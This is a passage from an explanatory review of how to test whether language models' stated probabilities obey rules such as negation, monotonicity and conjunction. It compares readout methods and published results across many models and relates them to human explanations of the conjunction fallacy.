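Jev and Qwen's written numbers have the same signed mean, +0.054, for different reasons. Jev assigns too much probability to single labels, while Qwen's written numbers are too high for statements with "not". The next-token readout is too low everywhere and lowest on "either Y or Z", which contains no "not", so trouble with negation can't fully explain the low values. A general bias towards "no" would fit better, although a bias of fixed size would not explain why the complements are lowered more than the single labels.

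Jev and Qwen's next-token readout had much closer results on monotonicity, which was tested with pairs such as "inconclusive" and "not affirmative". Jev broke the rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's readout did so in 14.5%. The mean reversals were 0.013 for Jev and 0.033 for Qwen's readout.

A readout can miss badly on complements and still get the order right in most pairs, because a constant bias changes the sum of two probabilities but not the difference between them. If a readout takes 0.13 off every answer, a claim and its complement sum to 0.74 instead of 1, while the gap between a narrower and a broader claim stays the same. The claims in this test are also far apart, with an average gap of 1/3 for coherent answers, so it usually takes a large error to reverse their order.

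Li and colleagues checked whether Jev's lead over Qwen's next-token readout had some cause other than coherence. In the 253 pairs where both systems gave the claim a similar probability, Jev's mean miss fell to 0.028, while Qwen's fell only to 0.257. Leaving out the labels whose negation is a double negative raised Qwen's mean miss to 0.385, compared with 0.057 for Jev.

The study did not control for paraphrase, so Jev's 0.064 may partly reflect sensitivity to wording. An earlier audit that Li and colleagues cite found that, in a different task, Jev's misses on negated questions were no larger than the changes from rewording a question. Qwen's 0.293 is harder to attribute to wording, because the probabilities it gave for two descriptions of the same complement differed by only 0.106 on average.

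The size of Jev's lead over Qwen depends on how we obtain the probabilities. Jev's mean miss is less than a quarter of Qwen's when we use next-token probabilities, and about half of Qwen's when we use written numbers.

### Why near-certain answers pass

Matta and colleagues tried all three readouts on one reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They measured how sure the model was of its own answers, whereas most paired-claim tests supply the claim. The model answered each question 16 times. For the written number, it then stated the probability that its answer was correct. For the next-token readout, it was given the question and the proposed answer and replied "True" or "False". For sample agreement, the model also grouped answers with the same meaning, and the score was the group's share of the samples.

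Their test of monotonicity compared a two-step question with an easier question that contained the answer to the first step. By sample agreement, the model was more confident in the harder question in 31.0% of cases. For the readouts with answers near certainty, the figure was 4.9%. (The paper gives this one number while discussing written numbers and true/false probabilities together, so it may describe only one of them.)

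The low figure does not mean those readouts are more coherent, because a reversal requires the easier question to get the lower score, which is impossible if its score is 1, the maximum. If a readout gives the easier question exactly 1 in 95% of cases, then at most 5% of pairs can be reversed, even if the model ignores the logic completely. Ties pass under Matta and colleagues' scoring, but nearly all the same answers would fail under Freedman and Toni's strict scoring.

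They made this worse by taking the highest score among the 16 answers as the model's confidence in the question. If a model writes "1.0" after only one answer in five, at least one of 16 answers gets a 1.0 with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%.

Only one answer to a quiz question can be right, so the probabilities of all the different answers should sum to 1. On 1,500 quiz questions, the totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.06 for the written numbers and 4.13 for the true/false readout. For comparison, six different answers with a probability of 1 each would total 6, which is off by 5. Sample agreement always passes this test because each answer's probability is its share of the same 16 samples, and those shares always sum to 1.

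The near-certain written numbers also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the written number is higher for the right one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For sample agreement, the figure is 83%. That is a good reason to prefer sample agreement for this model, but it doesn't make the 31.0% a reliable count of contradictions.

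### Do two-step questions guarantee the inequality?

The questions came from *MuSiQue* (2021), a collection of questions made by joining two simple ones when the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. *ConRAG* (2026) quotes one example: "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, so the second step is "What currency is used in Belfast?" Matta and colleagues argue that anyone who gets the full question right must also get the second step right, so a coherent model can't be more confident in the full question than in the second step.

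The argument fails because different first answers can lead to the same final answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to Giles having died in Belfast and 0.60 to Glasgow. It is certain that Glasgow uses the pound but only 90% sure about Belfast, since the Republic of Ireland uses the euro. Its probability that the currency is the pound is then

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.96

for the full question, and 0.90 for the second step. The model is more confident in the "harder" question and perfectly coherent. "The place where Giles died uses the pound" entails "Belfast uses the pound" only for someone who is sure that Giles died in Belfast.

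The two scores may also concern different answers, because Matta and colleagues compare the model's top answer to each question. A model that assigns a 95% probability to Giles having died in Dublin will answer "the euro" to the full question with a confidence of about 0.95, and may answer "the pound" to the second step with 0.90. These answers don't contradict each other, even though the model is wrong about where Giles died.

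MuSiQue filters out combinations in which someone could answer a step without knowing the previous answer. This stops a solver from skipping the first step, but a solver can still get that step wrong and the final answer right. For example, a solver that confuses Belfast with Glasgow would still name the right currency, because both cities use the same one.

It is also unclear which pairs the experiment used. The main text describes pairing the full question with the second step, but according to an appendix, the test used the *first* step, here "Where did Billy Giles die?" That pair is even less suitable, because a model can reasonably give 0.96 to the pound and at most 0.60 to any one city, as the model above does. A valid test would fix the claims in advance and compare "Giles died in Belfast, and Belfast uses the pound" with "Belfast uses the pound". The first claim entails the second,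 whatever probability the model gives to Giles having died in Belfast.

Sampling adds its own error. A share based on 16 samples has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, and the paper does not report how many violations sampling error alone would produce. If the true shares were 0.60 for the full question and 0.70 for the second step, sampling error would reverse their order roughly a fifth of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations are not sampling noise, because one type, sensitivity to paraphrase, grew as they increased the samples from 4 to 16. That is only weak evidence that the monotonicity violations are not noise.

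The temperature of 0.5 could also reverse some pairs. For example, a full question's top answer might have a probability of 0.50, with fifty other answers at 0.01 each, while the second step has two possible answers at 0.60 and 0.40. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the full question's top answer to 0.98, but the second step's only to 0.69.

Five other models had rates between 14% and 40%. Their standard errors of 7 to 9 points imply that each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions, which is too few to rank the models.

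The 31.0% is best read as how often sample agreement was higher on the full question. An unknown share of those cases are real contradictions. These objections don't affect the comparison between ways of measuring confidence, because it doesn't need the inequality to be valid. On the same kind of question pair, confidence was higher on the full question about six times as often with one measure as with another.

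### Tying the number to the claim

The probability a model writes can also be about the wrong thing. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) tested this on 12 scenarios. In a healthcare example from the same project, the claim is that a patient should receive antibiotics for a respiratory illness, and the complement adds "It is not the case that" to the front of the claim.

With the generic instructions, the model had to judge the claim "exactly as written" and fill in a field called "support_probability" with a number from 0 to 100. That name is ambiguous. If the evidence favours antibiotics, a model might write 80 for both the claim and its complement, using the number each time to indicate that the evidence supports giving the drug. The two answers would add up to 160 instead of 100, even though the model's assessment of the evidence was the same both times.

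The second set of instructions renamed the field to "p_target_true" and defined it as the probability that the exact claim was true or acceptable, not how relevant or persuasive the evidence was. If the claim began with "It is not the case that", the model had to score the negated claim itself.

Guo and Cui averaged three answers to each question and measured how far the sum of the two averages was from 100. With the stricter instructions, the error fell noticeably for Gemma 3 12B and modestly for Qwen3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved and had the largest error under both sets of instructions.

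Another result suggests that Gemma had been scoring the original claim instead of its complement. New evidence tended to move its answers about the complement in the wrong direction with the generic instructions, but in the right direction with the stricter ones. Part of Gemma's apparent incoherence therefore came from giving a probability for the wrong claim.

Llama's errors need a different explanation, which may be noise. Its answers to an identical question typically had a standard deviation of 11.55 points, while Qwen and Gemma usually repeated themselves exactly. Averaging three answers reduces Llama's figure to about 6.7 points. With that much noise, even a coherent model's probabilities for a claim and its negation would add up to a total that missed 100 by about 7.5 points on average. The experiment covered only 12 scenarios and three small models, so we can't use it to estimate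 how often models misread which number they are being asked for. But it is worth defining the number in the question, since that takes only a sentence.

### Testing with a single readout

Many testers can't choose how to obtain a model's probabilities. Kraisingkorn and colleagues could get neither token probabilities nor control over the temperature from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they had to rely on what the model wrote. A test that uses only one method can still be useful if the tester applies the result only to the numbers obtained that way. If those numbers are incoherent, nobody should use them as probabilities, whether the fault lies in the model's judgement or in the measurement. If they pass, numbers obtained from the same model by another method may still be incoherent.

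When several readouts are available, it is best to test the one people will act on, with the prompt they will use. A company that flags insurance claims when a model writes a number above 80 learns little from a test of next-token probabilities. Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt, including the formatting around it, because two prompts can give different results even if neither asks for confidence.

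When a model writes its probabilities as numbers, the tester should publish how often each value occurs, because a low rate of reversals means little if most answers are 95 or 100. Testing negations as well will catch a model that gives every claim a high probability. Averaging several answers also helps, though Andrews and Sarkar found that it improved coherence only modestly.

A test that uses next-token probabilities should check how much probability falls on words other than "yes" and "no". In 30% of the "either Y or Z" questions, Qwen gave those two words a combined probability below 0.80. When Li and colleagues left out such answers, the mean miss on that kind of complement fell from 0.343 to 0.278. The results should also include the signed mean, which can reveal a bias towards "yes" or "no" that a monotonicity test would mostly fail to detect.

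Sample agreement needs far more than 16 samples if the claims' probabilities are close together. For a probability of 0.5, reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes 100 samples per question. The tester also has to state the sampling temperature.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven decision models with software that returned a field called "confidence" next to the probabilities. This field was only the highest probability, rescaled. If a model splits two options 0.90 to 0.10, the field shows 0.80, and it shows 0.80 again when the model correctly reverses the split for the complement. A tester who used the field by mistake would get a total of 1.60 from a coherent pair, rather than 1. Some of these models also changed their answers when related questions arrived together, so it is safer to send each question in its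 own request.

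## How often do recent models break the rules?

Recent models break the rules in fewer than 1% of pairs on some tests and in more than half on others. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, though models have also improved since the first results.

Fluri and colleagues published early figures for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in June 2023. Their negation check used 175 pairs of forecasting questions, such as whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 and whether half or less will be. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the score used the median of several runs. The researchers scored violations on each check from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.20 as strong.

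| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall, records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.34 on average, which is no better than random numbers would do. GPT-4's sum was off by 0.10 on average. Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this, since Fluri and colleagues found fewer than a fifth as many strong violations when they repeated identical questions instead of paraphrasing them.

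The third check, "monotonicity", uses forecasts of quantities instead of probabilities. One question is how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. This tests entailment indirectly. If at least 10,000 people have climbed it by 2028, then at least 10,000 have climbed it by 2032, so a coherent forecaster's median estimate can't be lower for a later year. The score depends only on the order of the five forecasts. Swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years gives a score of 0.05. Swapping those for 2025 and 2032 gives exactly 0.20, which is still not enough to count as a strong violation. GPT-4 scored above 0.20 on 16% of the questions.

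Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 hardly improved on this check, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors after simple ones stop. But their score for this check is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the 0.20 threshold. The negation score doesn't take a square root and is much more lenient.

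### Claims and their complements

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5 made almost no errors on complements (a claim and its negation). The researchers repeated an experiment in which, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Americans each gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning various states and combinations of states. They ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants and told it to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and home state, as if the result were still unknown.

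The participants' probabilities for Trump and for Biden winning a state added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.248 on average. For GPT-5, the average difference was 0.00004, equivalent to about seven errors of one percentage point in 1,659 pairs. GPT-5's average probabilities put Trump more than 80 points ahead in Missouri and Montana and more than 30 points behind in Michigan and Nevada, so it was not avoiding errors by answering 50% every time.

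However, the set-up made this part of the test easy. The six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5's last seven answers were always in its context. When it reached the second question of a pair, it only had to subtract its answer to the first from 100. The result shows that GPT-5 applies the rule when both claims are in its context, but not whether it does so when the two questions are asked in separate conversations.

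Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probabilities of the good outcome and the bad one. The two should add up to 100%, but all 16 models missed by a sizeable amount on average. The average sum was too high for 14 of them, by between 4.2 points for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 and 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two models, both from Anthropic, fell short, Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.1 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 7.7.

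These are averages, so they don't directly give a violation rate. GPT-5.4's sums exceeded 100 by an average of 10.0 points, with a standard deviation of 7.0 between scenarios. If the sums follow a bell curve, about half of its pairs had sums more than 10 points away from 100. The same calculation gives about a quarter for Opus 4.6.

Cho and Koshiyama call the models with a positive excess optimistic and the other two pessimistic. These labels are misleading because the score is the signed mean of the misses, so exaggerating the chance of failure raises it as much as exaggerating the chance of success. In a smaller run, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave good outcomes an average of 49.8 and bad outcomes 56.4. It counts as optimistic even though its excess came from the questions about failure. Still, the score is fairly stable, since a model's average typically varied by 1.5 points across six languages,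 while the models differed from one another by 7.2.

The models made no such errors when the scenario stated the probability. When told that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model gave probabilities for the claim and its negation that added up to 100%. So these models can do the arithmetic of negation, and their errors appear when they have to estimate the probability themselves, separately for each question.

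Small models produced some of the largest violations of 2026. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, used three open models with three or four billion parameters to simulate people in a social network. Each simulated person sees a claim, their own current probability for it and their neighbours' probabilities, then reports a new probability. Imel and Qi also restated each situation in terms of the opposite claim. For a box that holds either a red or a blue token, "the token is red" becomes "the token is blue", the person's own 0.25 becomes 0.75, and a neighbour's 0.80 becomes 0.20. Both versions contain the same information, so the two reports should sum to 1.

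In 2,304 situations taken from a running simulation, the two reports of Qwen3-4B summed to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, they missed 1 by 0.33 on average, again about as much as random numbers. (Some of the negations of these real claims changed the tense or the strength of the wording, so a few pairs may not be exact complements.)

The token test has no such problem, and in one version the prompt even included an audit record that stated the colour. Qwen got 215 of 288 pairs exactly right in that version. Its mean miss was still 0.17, so the other 73 pairs must have missed by about 0.67 on average. A tester who looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that Qwen was usually slightly off.

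Imel and Qi also tested the two most likely other explanations for the errors, wording and random noise. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning moved the answers only a tenth to a half as much as the complement test did. Noise didn't explain the errors either, at least for Qwen, which gave the same answer in all 80 repetitions of each question when it was given the evidence. The errors also carried over into later rounds. When two simulated populations started as exact mirror images and fed their reports back to one another for five rounds, they drifted apart with all three models.

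### Narrower and broader claims

Models that fail on complements can do well when one claim entails the other. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no errors on English pairs in which the narrower claim adds a condition, while Haiku 4.5 made errors on 5% of pairs and Mistral Large on 10%. All the published rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per model. A model with a true error rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 20 pairs, so the zeros are encouraging but fall well short of showing that these models no longer make such errors.

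GPT-5 did worse on this rule than on complements. Imannezhad and colleagues asked for the probability that a candidate would win one state *and* another result would occur in a second state. GPT-5 gave the combination a higher probability than at least one of its parts in 18.8% of cases, and people did so in 58.5%. Combinations with "or" must be at least as probable as each part, but GPT-5 gave them a lower probability in 18.7% of cases and people did in 57.5%.

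Two features of the test help to explain why GPT-5 failed here after its near-perfect score on complements. First, it gave the single-state probabilities at the start, and none of them was still in view from the eighth combined question onwards. Second, the pairs left little room for error. GPT-5's average answers put Trump at about 91% in Missouri and 68% in Ohio. If Trump wins Ohio, he has almost certainly won Missouri too, so the probability of winning both should be only slightly below 68%. Any excess over the Ohio figure broke the rule, so an error of a point or two was enough. To exceed both single-state probabilities, the combined probability would have to be more than 20 points too high, and GPT-5 almost never made an error that large.

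The two error rates are probably not independent evidence either. Probability theory requires

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If a model's probabilities satisfy this equation but it gives "A and B" two points more than A, it must give "A or B" two points less than B. The two errors then occur together, which would explain why their rates are nearly equal and why the runs with more errors on "and" also had more errors on "or". The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. Some of the correlation between runs may be due to their using two different sets of states, one of which produced more errors than the other.

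Models scored best on number thresholds. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on events from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real outcomes. Some events have thresholds as outcomes, such as a bitcoin price above $200,000 or above $220,000. The 21 models and settings ordered the probabilities of neighbouring thresholds correctly between 90.1% and 99.9% of the time, with ties counted as correct. GPT-5 got 96.2% right with minimal reasoning, 99.0% with medium and 99.9% with high.

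The models may not deserve full credit for this, because the prompt included the current market prices for the same event. Traders can profit from prices in the wrong order, so these prices tend to be close to coherent, and a model that stayed near them would score well without working out the logic. The same caveat applies to outcomes that exclude one another, such as which team will win a championship. The models' probabilities for those summed to one, within a tolerance, about 99% of the time.

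### When the evidence changes and the claim does not

Cho and Koshiyama's "dose-response" test keeps the claim the same and adds evidence to the scenario in four steps, each meant to push the probability further in one direction. For the five models with error rates of 0–10% on narrower claims, the probability moved the wrong way on 28–33% of the steps in English. The highest rate in any language was 47%, for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese.

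Giving a narrower claim a higher probability than a broader one is an error, but a move in the wrong direction here may not be. A new fact raises the probability of a claim only if that fact is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and people can disagree about that. For example, learning that a student has hired a tutor could raise the estimated chance that they will pass an exam, because tutoring helps, or lower it, because struggling students are more likely to hire tutors. Someone who lowers the estimate has not contradicted themselves, even if whoever wrote the test expected it to rise.

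This probably doesn't explain all of the reversals. An answerer who ignored the evidence and moved up or down at random would reverse about 50% of the steps, and 30% is fairly close to that. But the models do respond to plain good or bad news. In another of Cho and Koshiyama's experiments, one favourable sentence raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet by 13 to 15 points on average, and one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Perhaps the models recognise clear evidence but handle small additions to it badly, or perhaps the steps were so small that noise and rounding often hid them, but we can't tell which from the published rates.

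Fluri and colleagues ran an earlier test of this type with bail decisions, where it is harder to dispute how the answer should change. GPT-3.5-turbo decided on bail for 1,560 suspects and then for versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 5% of cases, it refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to each case having few facts, which let the model apply a simple rule.

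### Fourteen linked claims

The widest comparison of 2026 models is the stock-return test by Andrews and Sarkar, which covers 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date, a model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 linked claims about the next day's return. Each question went into a separate session, as if different users had asked.

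The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. This profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, so GPT-OSS-120B's 14 probabilities would typically become coherent if each could move by up to 0.2 percentage points, while some of Mistral Small's would have to move by about 20.

GPT-OSS-120B would show almost no violations at the tolerances other testers use. On 94 of the 100 stock-days, its average profit over five runs was below 0.01, so the profit in any one run was below 0.05. The profit is always at least half the distance between any complement pair's sum and 1, so every pair on those days had a sum less than 0.10 from 1.

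Surprisingly, the most coherent model is an open-weight one from August 2025, not one of the newer commercial models. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed experiments partly because they had noticed its coherence in early trials on other data. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasoned before answering.

The detailed experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, and they show that a good score can easily get worse. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking the question. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect, as did a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note saying that the user felt optimistic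 and one saying that their gut feeling put the probability at around 70%.

A number like 70% can push the sum of two coherent probabilities away from 1. Suppose a model starts with coherent probabilities for a claim and its complement, and the note pulls each of them a tenth of the way towards 0.70. Their sum rises from 1 to 0.9 + 0.14 = 1.04. A pull towards 0.50 would leave the sum unchanged.

The gut-feeling note is not a completely fair test, though, because the user gives 70% for whichever claim the question contains. The user leans towards the claim in one session and towards its complement in another, so a model that gives such opinions a little weight has different information each time. The coffee and the phone battery are better evidence, because neither has any bearing on the stock.

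Relevant information had mixed effects on coherence. Listing how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to count the returns itself, start from those proportions and then use its judgement made the answers much less coherent, possibly because it counted or adjusted differently in each session. Naming the company made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline reduced coherence further.

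The most striking change came from asking about several claims at once.

| What each query contains | Incoherence, compared with one claim per query |
|---|---|
| A claim and its complement | Lower |
| Two claims, neither of which entails the other | Higher |
| All 14 claims | Almost zero, about what rounding would cause |

When one message contained the whole set of claims, the model gave probabilities that fitted together, so its incoherence on separate questions doesn't come from an inability to work out how the claims are related. Fluri and colleagues found a smaller version of this effect in 2023. Telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and then answer both cut its strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%. But users will rarely ask for all 14 probabilities in one message, so the scores from separate questions are closer to what they will get.

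Answers were more incoherent when the claims had more connections between them. Andrews and Sarkar tested this by comparing sets of eight claims each. Four of the claims placed one stock's return in each of the four ranges, and the other four combined a range for that stock with a range for a second stock. In the linked sets, the probabilities of the four combinations had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities. In the other sets, the combinations used different ranges for the first stock, so this constraint didn't apply. The profit was higher in the linked sets by about 0.001, and by 0.002 in a version with two days instead of two stocks. Some increase is expected because the linked sets contain one more equation that the answers can violate.

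### Why the rates differ so much

The same model can get very different scores on the same rule. The table compares results for narrower and broader claims.

| Test | Model | Help in the prompt | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Toni, narrower claims | GPT-4o | None | Reversals and ties | 34% |
| Freedman and Toni, broader claims | GPT-4o | None | Reversals and ties | 26% |
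| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | GPT-4o | Market prices | Reversals | 7% |
| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | GPT-5, medium reasoning | Market prices | Reversals | 1% |
| Imannezhad and colleagues, "and" | GPT-5, medium reasoning | Last seven answers | Reversals | 19% |
| Cho and Koshiyama | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Reversals | 0% |

GPT-4o's rate falls from about 30% to 7% between the first two tests. Counting ties as correct must account for some of the drop, but the claims in the second test are also easier to compare. A price above $220,000 is obviously above $200,000, whereas relating two sentences about history or intelligence requires working out what they mean. The market prices may also have helped, and we can't separate these causes using the published figures.

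GPT-5's rate rose instead, from 1% to 19%, at the same reasoning setting. In the election test, the model had to give its first impression while playing a member of the public, and it had no prices to guide its estimates. The combined claims were also often nearly as probable as one of their parts.

Tolerance matters most when testing a claim and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. With random numbers, the sum is off by more than 0.20 in 64% of pairs and by more than 0.10 in 81%. GPT-4 failed on 10.9% of pairs in 2023, and GPT-4o failed on 59% in Freedman and Toni's test. These figures don't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because the tests differed. GPT-4's figure uses the looser limit of 0.20 and comes from forecasting questions that the model reasoned through in writing, while GPT-4o's comes from disputed claims and a prompt that asked for only a number.

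The newest models pass the simple version of this check on self-contained problems, even when the questions are asked separately. In October 2026, Potash tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that probabilities that should sum to one typically came within 0.02 of it. The problems supplied all the evidence needed to answer them, such as the track records of news sources or the log of a pump inspection. A disputed claim about ancient diets comes with no such records, so a model has to identify and weigh the evidence anew in each conversation.

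## Why would a model give a narrower claim the higher probability?

Psychologists have argued for decades about why people make this mistake. Their explanations predict different patterns of error, so paired-claim tests can help choose between them. The last three rows of the table cover explanations that apply mainly to language models.

| Explanation | A claim and its complement | Narrower claims | Broader claims |
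|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance: a claim seems probable if it fits the picture | No fixed total | Too high if the added detail fits | Too low if a fitting detail is missing |
| Support: naming the parts of a claim makes it seem more probable | Sum to 1 | Too high if they name parts that the base claim leaves unsaid | Higher if they list their parts |
| Noise: coherent probabilities with random error on top | Sum to 1 on average | Reversed at most about half the time | Reversed at most about half the time |
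| Remembered puzzles | Right on familiar wording | Right on familiar wording | Right on familiar wording |
| Poor handling of "not" | Wrong total | Little effect | Little effect |
| A pull from the wording | Depends on the wording | Too high if detail attracts the model | Higher if hedging attracts the model, which hides errors |

### Judging by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". So did 85% of 32 doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability. Tversky and Kahneman named this error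 the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this by *representativeness*, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the fit. Another group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and the average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98. When they left out the sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the combination as less probable than either of its parts.

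A detail can also make a claim seem more probable by explaining it. In one problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen Mr F. was more likely to have had a heart attack *and* be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the claim about age was about an unrelated Mr G. instead, the error rate fell to 29%. The separate probabilities were the same in both versions, so the link between age and heart attacks must have caused much of the error.

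In paired-claim tests, testers look for details that make the narrower claim believable. If a model judges by resemblance, those details will produce the most reversals, where the model gives the narrower claim the higher probability.

The evidence that language models do this is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews earlier findings that GPT-3 made the Linda error and that replacing the trigger words in a modified Linda problem with meaningless codes reduced violations. Representativeness would predict the second result, because a meaningless code doesn't resemble anything.

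Jhang also wrote 20 new character sketches. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends in the hills with a camera and a notebook of bird species. The unlikely claim is that he drives a long-haul truck, and the narrower claim adds that he belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked about each claim separately, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at high reasoning effort) gave the combinations a lower average probability than the unlikely claims alone, as the rule requires. The order could still be reversed on particular sketches, but these models did not show the strong, general preference for the combination that people showed with Linda.

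When GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and two settings of Gemini Flash were asked about each statement separately, the combination's probability relative to the unlikely claim was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than when one message contained all the statements. The claims are so improbable that a difference of a few points can be enough to put the combination above the unlikely claim.

### Do readers take "bank teller" to mean "not a feminist"?

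Someone who sees both statements about Linda may take "bank teller" as a contrast, meaning "a bank teller who is not a feminist". A person can coherently judge a feminist bank teller more probable than a non-feminist one. If the students read the question this way, they misunderstood it but made no error of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out. They first asked 119 students to rate each statement from 1 to 9 instead of choosing between them, since it makes sense to rate two statements even if one includes the other. The average rating was 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for the combination, and 82% of the students rated the combination higher.

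They then added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the broader statement. That wording leaves little room for the contrasting reading, but 57% of 75 students rated the combination higher, and 16% rated it lower.

In a medical version, doctors ranked symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have by how likely they were. On average, 91% of their answers ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

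The contrast can't arise if each person sees only one statement. In July 1982, professional forecasters gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A separate group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes, the first group could not have read the claim as "suspension but no invasion", because nobody had mentioned an invasion.

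Another experiment avoided the words "and" and "probability". Students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those playing for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without its first green. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but its mix of colours is closer to the die's.

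The objection still explains part of the Linda result. When students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, the error rate was 56%, compared with 85% when students were asked directly which statement was more probable. Some people may take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible", and a bet makes that reading less natural. In a different problem, about heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when the question asked for numbers of people out of 100 instead of percentages.

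Like the forecasters, a model that answers each question in a separate session can't contrast the base claim with a narrower claim it has not seen, so the objection is weak against most paired-claim tests. It is stronger when a tester shows the model both claims and asks which is more probable.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people give probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of H rather than its alternative A is

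s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Suppose "death by accident" has a support of 20 and "death from any other cause" has a support of 80. The judged probability of an accident is 20/100, or 0.20, and the judged probability of another cause is 80/100, or 0.80. The two probabilities always sum to one because each is a share of the same total support.

Now we replace "accident" with "traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident". The event is the same, but the list brings more cases to mind. If support rises to 30, the judged probability becomes 30/110, or 0.27. Spelling out the alternative instead lowers the judged probability of an accident. If people judge the parts separately, their probabilities usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole.

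Support theory therefore allows a narrower claim to receive a higher probability than a broader one. "A traffic accident or a drowning" could have a support of 25, more than the 20 for "an accident", because it names causes that the broader description leaves unstated. But the probabilities of a claim and its complement should still sum to one.

The original theory therefore doesn't fit models whose probabilities for a claim and its complement consistently sum to too much or too little. It doesn't always fit people either. *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* reports some pairs that sum to more than one and others that sum to less, and extends the theory by letting people treat the claim they are asked about differently from its alternative. The extended theory can accommodate the models' totals, but it no longer predicts that each pair sums to one, and that prediction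 is what made the complement test informative.

Li and colleagues' results also don't show the unpacking effect. Both Jev and Qwen's next-token readout gave "either Y or Z" a lower average probability than "not X", even though "either Y or Z" spells out the possibilities that "not X" covers.

### Coherent probabilities with noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people reason by the rules of probability but make random errors along the way. In their model, a person estimates the probability of rain by counting the remembered days on which it rained. Each memory has a small chance *d* of being misread, so a wet day counts as dry or a dry day as wet. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

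P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = d + (1 − 2d)P.

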